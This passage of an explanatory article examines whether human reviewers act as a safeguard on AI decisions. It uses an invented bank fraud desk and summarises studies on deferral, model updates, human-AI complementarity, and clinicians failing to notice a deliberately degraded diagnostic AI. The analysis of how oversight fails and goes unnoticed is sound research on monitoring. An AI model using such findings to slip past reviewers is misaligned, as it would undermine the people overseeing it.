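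Even the outcomes that do arrive may come late. Pix customers have 80 days to contest a payment. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that 35% of victims report quickly, with a median delay of 20 minutes, and that the rest take a median of five days. In their simulated 20-day windows, victims reported about a quarter of the stolen value only after the window had closed. The latest week therefore looks safer than it was. A fair comparison uses the complaints received after seven days, both for this week and for earlier weeks. Complaints are also noisy, since banks accept fewer than one in five.

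Software can monitor the alerts and scores without waiting for outcomes. This will catch a sudden influx of unfamiliar cases, but not the gang in band C, whose payments get the same scores as honest ones. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey of methods that choose which cases to label, concludes that a change in how the features relate to the outcome is hard to detect without any labels. One remedy it describes is to track the model's error rate on the few labels that people collect.

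### Choosing what to change

The desk can't tell from the extra finds in band C alone what to repair. If a data feed has broken, the bank should fix it, because a new threshold would only hide the fault. If victims report frauds that analysts had read and released, the analysts need new instructions, with examples. If the scores no longer separate the new frauds from honest payments, the model needs retraining, but at six finds a day the desk will take a month to collect 180 examples.

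A threshold change can take effect the same day. The chance of fraud in C has risen from 1.7% to 6.7%, above the 4.8% at which blocking becomes cheaper than releasing. Blocking the unread alerts in C saves 10,000 a day. Moving the analysts from B to C as well saves only another 983.

Those savings come with more disruption for honest customers. Under the cheapest rule, 34 fewer frauds get through each day, but the number of honest payments wrongly blocked rises from about 64 to 524. If a wrong block really costs more than about 74, rather than the assumed 50, the old rule was better. Updating the threshold affects how many customers are inconvenienced for each fraud stopped, so someone with the authority to make that choice should approve it, even if the update looks like routine maintenance.

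The desk must also decide how sure it needs to be before switching rules. Six finds in one day are compatible with about 15 to 87 frauds in C. A week with 42 finds narrows the range to between 29 and 54, and blocking C is worthwhile at 29 or more. But waiting a week costs about 77,000 if the change is real, while switching to the cheapest rule by mistake costs about 13,800 a day. If C could only contain either 10 frauds or 40, the desk should switch once it thought 40 was about 56% likely, which is much less certainty than a scientist would want. The desk could also gather more evidence first. Moving 100 reviews from B to C for a day doubles the evidence and costs about 2,000 if nothing has changed.

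### Testing the new rule and keeping a fallback

Old records are a poor test of a new rule because they don't show what would have happened to the payments the old rule blocked, or how criminals would respond to the new one. A simulator can record which payments are fraudulent, whether or not the rule blocks them. PixSim, by Zeimarani and colleagues, does this for Pix.

One study compared several rules for screening payments, including a fixed rule and a queue-aware rule. The fixed rule sends payments to analysts above one score and blocks them above a higher one. The queue-aware rule never blocks automatically, and it sends fewer payments to analysts as their queue grows. With six analysts, criminals kept 12% of the value they went after under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule, compared with 79% when the banks did nothing. With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts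 expired unread and those payments went through, so criminals kept about 32% under either rule. A bank may therefore need to revise its rule when staff leave, even if the fraud hasn't changed. The share of alerts that expired under the fixed rule also depended on shift timing. It was 52% when the bank spread analysts evenly over the day, but only 2% when the same total hours followed the flow of payments.

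Gradual drift did less damage than one might expect. The researchers trained the model on 20 days of data, then let the types of fraud, the amounts and the speed of the criminals shift over the next 70 days. The fixed rule stayed ahead and losses were no higher than in the stable scenario, though wrong blocks per day rose by between 5% and 14%. When the researchers instead multiplied fraud by five suddenly and left the rules and the team unchanged, losses rose to between 37% and 59%. The queue-aware rule's threshold reached its built-in maximum of 0.999 and could no longer hold alerts back, so 56% of them expired. Tests of an adaptive rule should therefore go beyond the range within which it can adapt.

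Testing many options can make one look better than it is. In an exploratory comparison with four analysts, the queue-aware rule beat the fixed one by 4.6 percentage points of the value at stake. In ten new simulations with a criterion fixed in advance, the difference shrank to 1.7 points and could have been due to chance. A bank that tries a dozen thresholds on the same month of data will likewise find an apparent winner, so it should confirm that threshold on fresh data. It shouldn't take the threshold from PixSim, because the analysts' speed and accuracy there are assumptions and every simulated bank applies the same rule.

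To switch cautiously, the bank can first run the new rule alongside the old one without acting on its results, so that staff can see where the two disagree. It can then apply the new rule to a random sample of alerts and compare outcomes before extending it. The bank should decide beforehand what result would make it go back. Going back to the old rule is a bad fallback while the gang is still active, because it costs 39,183 a day. A measure that doesn't depend on the model, such as a temporary cap on transfers to new recipients, is safer.

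### Rules that adjust after every case

Some methods revise the rule continuously instead of waiting for somebody to notice a problem. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) have a person and an AI build a shared list of possible answers. For example, a doctor lists the diagnoses she finds plausible. The AI then removes any it rates too unlikely and adds any likely ones she left out, using a separate cutoff for each step. The hospital sets a target for each of two error rates: how often the AI removes a correct diagnosis the doctor listed, and how often the final list still lacks a correct diagnosis she missed.

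Once the true diagnosis is known, the method moves one of the cutoffs. Suppose the target for striking out correct diagnoses is 5% and the step size is 0.02. The cutoff loosens by 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 whenever the AI strikes out a correct diagnosis, and it tightens by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 whenever the AI keeps one. These movements balance when the AI strikes out 1 in 20 correct diagnoses. The correction is the same whether the patients changed, the model got worse or the doctor started listing more diagnoses because she had learned how the AI behaves.

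Noorani and colleagues prove that the long-run average error rate approaches its target under any kind of drift. With these settings, after *N* cases in which the doctor had listed the correct diagnosis, the error rate is within 1.019 / (0.02 × *N*) of the target. That is about 5 percentage points after 1,000 cases, as large as the target itself, and half a point after 10,000. Bigger steps tighten the guarantee sooner but make the lists grow and shrink more erratically.

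In tests, the researchers changed the noise in a stream of images, or had people's lists grow from two labels to three. The method's error rates stayed close to their targets, while those of fixed cutoffs drifted away. A separate test without drift used synthetic patients and a simulated doctor whose single diagnosis was right 71% of the time. With GPT-5, the joint list contained the right diagnosis in 91% of cases and had 1.59 entries on average. With the weaker GPT-4o, the figures were 90% and 2.84. The method makes up for a weaker model by lengthening the lists, so a hospital should watch their length as well as the error rate.

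The fraud desk could make little use of this method. Each case has only two possible answers, so a list containing both, "fraud or honest", gives an analyst no information. The method also needs the true answer after every case, but the desk's labels are selective and arrive late. It suits work where the true answer is known soon regardless of the decision, such as forecasting demand for hospital beds.

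### When the reviewer changes

People's accuracy shifts during a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an experiment in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The basic deferral rule compares the person's chance of being right with the model's. The paper replaces the person's average chance with their chance at that moment. Its system estimates this current chance with a network that carries information from one case to the next, including whether the person's last checked decision was correct.

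They tested it with simulated reviewers. In one experiment, the reviewers sorted small photographs, and their accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. For an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through, the system was right on 93.7% of images, compared with 90.4% for ordinary deferral. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. In another experiment, a simulated radiologist tired over a working week. The system's AUROC (the chance that it scores a scan with a finding above a scan without one) rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make differences between methods visible, so this is not an estimate of what a hospital would gain.

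Most of the benefit came from what the system had already learned about the usual course of a session, rather than from following the reviewer's recent results. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the reviewer was right, accuracy on the photographs fell by at most 0.36 points. A desk might therefore get much of the gain from a timetable that sends fewer difficult cases late in a shift. Feedback helped more when the reviewer departed from her usual pattern.

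*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose accuracy depends on how many cases she has already handled. Her accuracy rises as she warms up, peaks, and then declines along an S-shaped curve. After the peak, each case she handles makes her slightly worse at later ones, so the system has to save her for the cases where she helps most, while keeping her workload between a set minimum and maximum. The researchers scored each method by its average accuracy over all possible splits of the work between person and AI. On a standard set of photographs, their method scored 74.0 and the best rival 71.0. On three other image sets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. The lead was larger, 71.7 against 67.5, when the reviewer's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases.

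Here too, every reviewer was simulated. Zhang and colleagues did take one fatigue curve from a real study, in which radiologists' detection rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but they applied it to images of colon tissue. Their model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that a mid-session break doesn't help.

Fatigue matters more when the person and the AI perform almost equally well. If tiredness caused the fraud desk's analysts to catch 70% of frauds instead of 90%, reviewing an alert in the changed band C would save about 24 instead of 38. Review would still be better than blocking until they caught only about a third of frauds. Where a radiologist and a model are almost equally accurate, a small decline in the radiologist's accuracy is enough to change who should decide.

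A more serious difficulty for a safeguard against changing risks is that Mou and colleagues assume only the reviewer changes and the task stays the same. If a new scam appears and analysts start to make mistakes, the system would respond as if the analysts were tired and give more cases to the model, which may be even worse at recognising the scam. Once the system rarely defers to the reviewer, it also gets little evidence that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case now and then to check, which is random review again, used here to measure the reviewer. They also want experts to be able to override the system, and they warn that employers could misuse its records to monitor staff.

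### When a better model makes the joint result worse

Retraining, the obvious response to drift, can make a reviewer's knowledge of where the model fails outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on the elderly.

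Suppose a doctor uses an AI model's predictions for 1,000 patients. The old model is wrong about 50 patients, all of a kind that she has learned to check, and she corrects every error. The new model is wrong about only 20, but they are elderly patients whose predictions she accepts without checking. Although the new model makes 30 fewer errors, the number of errors in the joint decisions rises from 0 to 20.

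Bansal and colleagues observed this effect in an online game with paid workers. For each of 150 objects, a worker could accept an AI's advice or work out the answer at no risk and for no reward. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, and workers had to learn which objects it got wrong. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced errors on new kinds of objects, workers earned less than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn the new version's weaknesses. When the update only removed errors, they earned more. Workers got immediate feedback on every object, so a doctor or fraud analyst who waits weeks for outcomes would probably take much longer to adjust.

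A developer can measure the problem before an update. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the invented hospital, the score is 930 out of 950, or 98%, but the 20 cases that the new model gets wrong are still worth examining. In one of their tests, a model that predicted deaths in hospital improved clearly with more training data, yet its compatibility score was only 40%. This case is extreme because the old model had learned from 200 examples and the new one from 5,000. They also added a penalty to training for errors on cases that the old model got right. Up to a point, this raised compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but raising it further reduced accuracy more.

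A fraud desk can't always keep a new model compatible with the old one, because a model that must catch a new scam has to behave differently. When it can't, reviewers need to know what has changed before their first shift with the new model. Telling them only that it is more accurate is risky, because that encourages them to accept its advice where it makes new errors. They need to see examples of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and to know which of their old warnings no longer apply. If the threshold has changed too, they need to know which payments will no longer reach them. At the invented desk, analysts who move from a mixture of B and C to C alone will find about 18 frauds a day. They found 19 or 20 before the gang appeared, so they can't tell from their daily count that they are now looking for a different kind of fraud.

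## Do people improve on the AI's decisions, especially in unfamiliar cases?

The invented fraud desk example assumes that analysts catch 90% of the frauds they read. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments to measure what real people add. On average, people with an AI's help do better than people without it, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. Defenders of human review often make the narrower claim that people are worth including for unusual cases that are new to the model. There is less evidence for that claim, and it is more mixed.

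### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 because they measured how well the person did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Many experiments tested several conditions, which gave 370 results to compare. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

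The experiments used different measures of success, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If reviewers' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points around the average, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments didn't show complementarity overall. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74). This gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers found signs that studies showing a gain over people alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

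In tasks where people chose between set options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). They did better than either alone when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 results this gain could have been due to chance. Accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation is a choice between set options, so the first result is the relevant one for a safeguard.

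An even larger difference depended on who was better at the task.

| Who does better alone | Joint result compared with the better party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In the first task, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, which is below the AI's own 73%. In the second task, they identified birds in photographs. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

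People's changes to the AI's answers therefore produced a net loss of four right answers per 100 hotel reviews and a net gain of 17 per 100 birds. If the errors of the person and the AI were independent, both would be wrong on about 12 hotel reviews in 100 and about 5 birds in 100, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would score about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People came close to that score on the birds but fell far short of it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits these numbers.

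These experiments compared different tasks, each with its own AI. They didn't make an AI worse after reviewers had got used to it being good, so they can't show whether reviewers would notice the change. They therefore don't establish that a joint decision is a safeguard once the AI deteriorates, even if the person then decides better than the AI.

The average is also a poor guide to how any particular desk would perform. Nearly all the variation between results (97.7%) reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and the researchers could explain only some of it. Most experiments counted all errors equally, so their results could understate the value of a reviewer who prevents a few very serious ones.

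Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance (interval −0.42 to 0.87). In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro advises leaving some tasks solely to people and others solely to AI.

All of these AI systems date from before mid-2023. Better systems will outperform people on more tasks, and when the AI outperformed people, joint decisions were less accurate than the AI's alone. If that pattern still holds, the typical reviewer now reduces accuracy in normal times by more than the reviewers in these experiments did.

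### Why confidence can't settle a disagreement

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that we can't rely on a rule such as letting whoever is more confident decide.

In this setting, each party states a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and a rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no. Here, a reliable rule is one that is right at least as often as the least accurate party, whatever the mix of cases. This is a low standard, but the only rules that meet it always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, following the majority and following the most confident party all fail to meet it.

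For example, an analyst and a model might each rate the same 100 alerts, giving every alert either an 80% or a 40% chance of being fraud.

| Alerts | Analyst | Model | Frauds | Analyst right | Model right | More confident party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
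| **100** | | | **60** | **70** | **70** | **60** |

Suppose a fraud analyst and an AI model rate the same 100 alerts, and both are calibrated. Each rates 50 alerts as 80% likely to be fraud, of which 40 are, and 50 as 40% likely, of which 20 are. Either one alone is right 70 times, but following whichever is more confident is right only 60 times. Averaging does no better, because 80% and 40% average to 60%, which still counts as fraud. Both methods wrongly treat as fraud the 20 alerts on which the analyst and the model disagree, all of which are harmless. In these cases, one rating reflects a warning sign and the other reflects a reason to think the alert is harmless.

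The desk could call an alert fraud only if both parties rate it at 80%. That rule is right 80 times, which is better than either party alone. But suppose fraudsters change their methods, so that all 20 disputed alerts are now frauds. So are 30 of the 40 alerts that both parties rate at 80% and 10 of the 40 that both rate at 40%. The analyst and the model are still calibrated, and each is still right 70 times. The desk's rule is now right only 60 times, while the desk would be right 80 times if it followed the more confident party.

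The stated probabilities are identical before and after the change, so they give the desk no sign of it. The desk can learn which rule to use only from records of how past disagreements turned out, and after a change those records are out of date. A desk that had learned the best rule from its own history would then do worse than either party alone.

The theorem shows that a rule will fail for some mix of cases, but not how common such a mix is. It applies only to yes-or-no decisions where all errors count equally, and to rules that use only the stated probabilities. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining judgments works. The first is independence, as in Condorcet's theorem of 1785, where a majority of independent jurors is right more often than any one of them if each is more likely to be right than wrong. Nobody can guarantee that a person and a model err independently.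 The second is knowledge of how the parties' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes, which methods for learning to defer are designed to estimate from data.

The remaining exception is when one party decides by default and the other overrides only mistakes it is certain about. If the overriding party is calibrated, it is always right when it states a probability of 100%, whatever the other party thinks. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because the other party's view may make those cases much less certain. People sometimes feel certain when they are wrong, so the guarantee holds only approximately for a human reviewer.

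### The broken-leg argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of an obvious mistake by a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema on Friday night. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the injury will keep him at home. Broken legs are so rare that the formula may never have included them.

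The argument supports human review only if the reviewer has information that the model lacks, recognises that it matters, and does not mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg cases. The last requirement is the most demanding because ordinary cases are so much more common.

Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 yes-or-no cases. In 1% of them, some decisive fact makes the AI's advice wrong. In the other 99%, the AI is right 90% of the time. The reviewer notices 80% of the decisive facts, but she also mistakenly sees one in 2% of the other cases. She overrides the AI whenever she thinks she has found one.

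| Effect of her overrides | 1 decisive fact in 100 cases | 5 decisive facts in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by noticing a real one | 80 | 400 |
| Errors corrected by luck | 20 | 19 |
| Right advice spoiled | 178 | 171 |
| Net change in correct decisions | −78 | +248 |

The reviewer would break even in the first column only if she mistakenly saw decisive facts in no more than about 1% of ordinary cases. In the second column, the same reviewer is a useful safeguard. A changing risk therefore strengthens the broken-leg argument, provided she recognises new decisive facts as well as she recognised the old ones.

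### Information the model lacks: the child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used county administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the tool marked an investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. Staff had therefore seen wrong scores, although most were close to the right ones.

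De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the tool's scores should have been and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 calls where staff had a choice. Staff investigated 66% of the calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

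The investigations suggest these were good decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other families in the same range. That comparison leaves out the families whom staff decided not to investigate.

This is the best field evidence that reviewers can protect against a faulty AI, but staff still followed most of the mistaken markings. Some of the resulting investigations may have been justified, because a score was counted as "wrong" if it differed from the model's correct output, and that output could also be wrong about the child. For scores that were too high, the researchers found a clear correction only in the highest range.

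The pattern also doesn't show that anyone noticed the fault. A worker who listens to the call, forms her own view and gives the score only some weight would produce the same figures. Her independent judgment is enough to protect a particular child, but if she doesn't realise that the score is wrong, she won't report the fault and it won't be fixed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Staff could hear the call and look up the correct records, so the fault hadn't affected their own information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. It also helped that the fault changed only the tool and not the families. When the risk itself changes, the reviewer's experience can become outdated along with the model's training data.

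### Recognising that it matters: teachers and wrong grades

Reviewers can fail to fully correct an error even with the right information in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers in each group that the suggested grade came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

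When the suggested grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.39 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added an estimated 0.30 points to the error (interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error under the colleague label. When the suggested grade was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

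The label mattered less than the errors teachers made under either label. The suggested grade was wrong by 3 points, and teachers' grades were off by almost 1.5 points even when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's. Nobody graded the same exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of this error the suggestion caused. An organisation that hides the source of its recommendations would probably still see most of these errors.

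The reason for the extra deference is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to how competent the grader seemed. However, teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague. They also gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings may partly reflect the grades they had just given. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51 or confident with technology, and close to zero among the others, but the data can't firmly establish that these groups differ.

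Reviewers sometimes catch harsh errors more readily than lenient ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly severe. A bank can't tell from either result whether its analysts will miss more wrong blocks or more wrong releases.

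The teachers had an easier task than most reviewers because the list almost gave them the answer. Real grading is more ambiguous, and teachers do it when they are tired or short of time. Goulas and colleagues say these conditions could make teachers either rely more on the AI or judge more independently.

### Seeing broken legs that aren't there: bail judges

In a large city on the US East Coast, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest. An algorithm gives them two risk scores and a recommendation. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of research on cases from October 2016 to March 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

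A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient or because she disagrees about who is risky. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, her choices are compared with releasing the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. If 14 of the judge's 80 commit misconduct and 12 of the algorithm's 80 would have, her choices have raised the misconduct rate from 15% to 17.5%.

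Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released people similar to those whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the outcomes of these releases to estimate the missing ones.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random whom to override.

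All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, including details of the charges and notes from court staff. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used the extra information. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the report, which predict more. In a survey, the worse judges put more emphasis on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges emphasised mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

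The worse judges also released fewer defendants after someone on release in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime. In the NBER summary's graph, their release rate falls by about 12 percentage points and then recovers. The better judges showed no such drop. One shocking case can look like the start of a trend, and a reviewer who responds to every such case will often react when the risk hasn't changed.

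An organisation can't identify its good reviewers by their override rates, which were similar in both groups of judges. Years of experience didn't distinguish the groups either, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single override policy suits everyone. Most of the judges would do better to follow the algorithm strictly, but requiring this of all of them would waste the skill of the best.

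The study's conditions were fairly favourable to the algorithm, because the city had tested it on local defendants and updated it to reflect recent ones. Even if the algorithm began to fail, a reviewer whose overrides are no better than random would rarely help. Such a reviewer rejects right and wrong advice at the same rate, so in yes-or-no decisions she improves accuracy only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time.

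### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

Most laboratory studies favour the AI because the test cases resemble the cases it was trained on. Researchers usually split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and test people on the other. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argued in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that this leaves people little to contribute, and designed experiments that included unfamiliar cases.

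The study used three datasets. Two covered criminal defendants, and the task was to predict whether someone would break the terms of release before trial or reoffend within two years. The models trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were unfamiliar to them. The third dataset contained short online biographies, and the task was to identify the person's profession. For this task, the models trained only on texts of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar. Online workers studied a few examples and then judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases with the AI's advice.

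The models were less accurate on unfamiliar cases, by about 10 percentage points for the younger defendants and about 7 points for the shorter biographies. On familiar cases, people who received the AI's advice tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three datasets, as in earlier research. On unfamiliar defendants, the gap narrowed, and people with advice sometimes did slightly better than the AI. They also accepted less of the AI's wrong advice about these defendants than about familiar ones.

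This only weakly supports the claim about unfamiliar cases. In one dataset, the AI was right about 68.4% of familiar defendants and people alone about 60.9%. A drop of 10 points puts the AI at around 58%. If people without advice were still right about 61% of the time on younger defendants, a team that only just beat the AI would be no better than people working alone. Liu and colleagues also chose the age limits to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible, and the participants weren't judges. The models were simple linear ones, far less capable than current systems, which may fail on different cases.

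With the biographies, people accepted the AI's advice more often on the unfamiliar cases than on the familiar ones, even though the AI was less accurate on the unfamiliar ones. This is probably because a very short biography gives a person less information too. The younger defendants were outside the model's training data, but the participants had met plenty of people under 25. A new type of scam may be more like the short biographies, because at first the analyst knows as little about it as the model does. She gains an advantage once a victim or a colleague tells her how the scam works, and she keeps that advantage until the bank retrains the model on the new cases.

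## Do reviewers notice when the AI's advice gets worse?

Most reviewers don't notice, judging by an experiment in which researchers gradually made a medical AI worse while doctors were using it. The doctors rejected many of the wrong recommendations, but few realised that the system itself had deteriorated. People do better when they learn the right answer soon after each decision, though even then they can keep relying on a failing system.

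### An AI that fails during use

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians working under supervision, and 11 were more experienced doctors. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests.

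The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves to produce these rates, and they used a pilot study to make the blocks about equally difficult.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half went through cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves. They listened, answered and rated their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Their first answers also served as the unassisted baseline.

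Participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last, while the accuracy of the unassisted first answers did not decline significantly. In the first block, participants with advice did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, after the AI had deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than people without it.

All of the AI's recommendations in the last block were wrong, and participants rejected 58% of them. Each recording had only two possible answers, so every wrong answer in that block matched the AI's. The invented reviewer in the first section rejected about the same share of wrong advice, but she remained slightly more accurate than she was without the AI because its advice was still right in most cases.

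The second block, where the AI was right 60% of the time, fits an older rule of thumb. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that an automated aid can be worse than no aid once its reliability drops below about 70–75%. The threshold must depend on how good people are without the aid.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported the decline. Even that figure may overstate how many had noticed, because asking about changes hints that there were some.

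Schlicker and her co-authors expected cognitive forcing, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice, to help. In the last block, however, participants who answered first were right only 52.1% of the time, close to chance, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. Over all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well. The 12.5-point gap in the last block is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, because scores varied a lot among the 24 people in each group. The experiment does not support this form of cognitive forcing, but it is weak evidence that it does harm.

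The last block is the hardest to interpret. There, the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was broken, so they can't say how much the mismatch contributed to the result. Everyone also heard the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the later ones.

Participants in the cognitive-forcing group judged the same mismatched recordings, equally late in the session, before they saw the AI's advice. These first answers remained accurate, which partly addresses the concerns about mismatch and tiredness. Both may still have made participants more willing to defer to the AI, and with only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest decline in the accuracy of the first answers.

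The AI's failure was unusually fast and complete. Real faults are often smaller or come and go, which should make them harder to notice. Doctors in a clinic also work under more time pressure, but they can compare the AI's answer with other information, such as the patient's general condition and vital signs.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Participants moved from one recording to the next without learning the right answer. Apart from the mismatched pictures, the main sign that the AI's advice had gotten worse was how often they disagreed with it. How clear that sign is depends on the reviewer's own skill.

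Suppose a reviewer is right in a share *u* of yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in a share *a*, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which is a share *u*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *u*)*a* of cases. The table gives the expected number of disagreements in ten cases for two invented reviewers.

| AI's accuracy | Reviewer who is right 80% of the time | Reviewer who is right 60% of the time |
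|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The better reviewer has a reasonable chance of noticing when the AI fails completely, but not the earlier decline, because even when the AI is right 90% of the time, she disagrees with it at least four times in about a quarter of blocks of ten cases. The weaker reviewer sees almost no change until the AI fails completely. Someone who is right only half the time disagrees with the AI in five cases out of ten, however accurate the AI is. A reviewer who loses skill through long use of an AI would therefore also lose some of her ability to tell when it fails.

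Frequent disagreement could also mean that either the AI or the reviewer is failing. In the heart-sound experiment, people seem to have doubted themselves first. Participants who answered before seeing the advice became less confident in their first answers, although these were about as accurate as before. This drop in confidence was clear by the third block, but a drop in trust in the AI was clear only by the fourth. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so participants still rated the AI as neutral when it was wrong every time.

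### Measuring the damage from wrong advice

A low score after wrong advice may mean that the advice misled people, or that the cases were too hard for them anyway. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) separates these explanations by comparing people's accuracy before and after they saw the wrong advice, and applies this and related measures to five public datasets covering 1,074 people.

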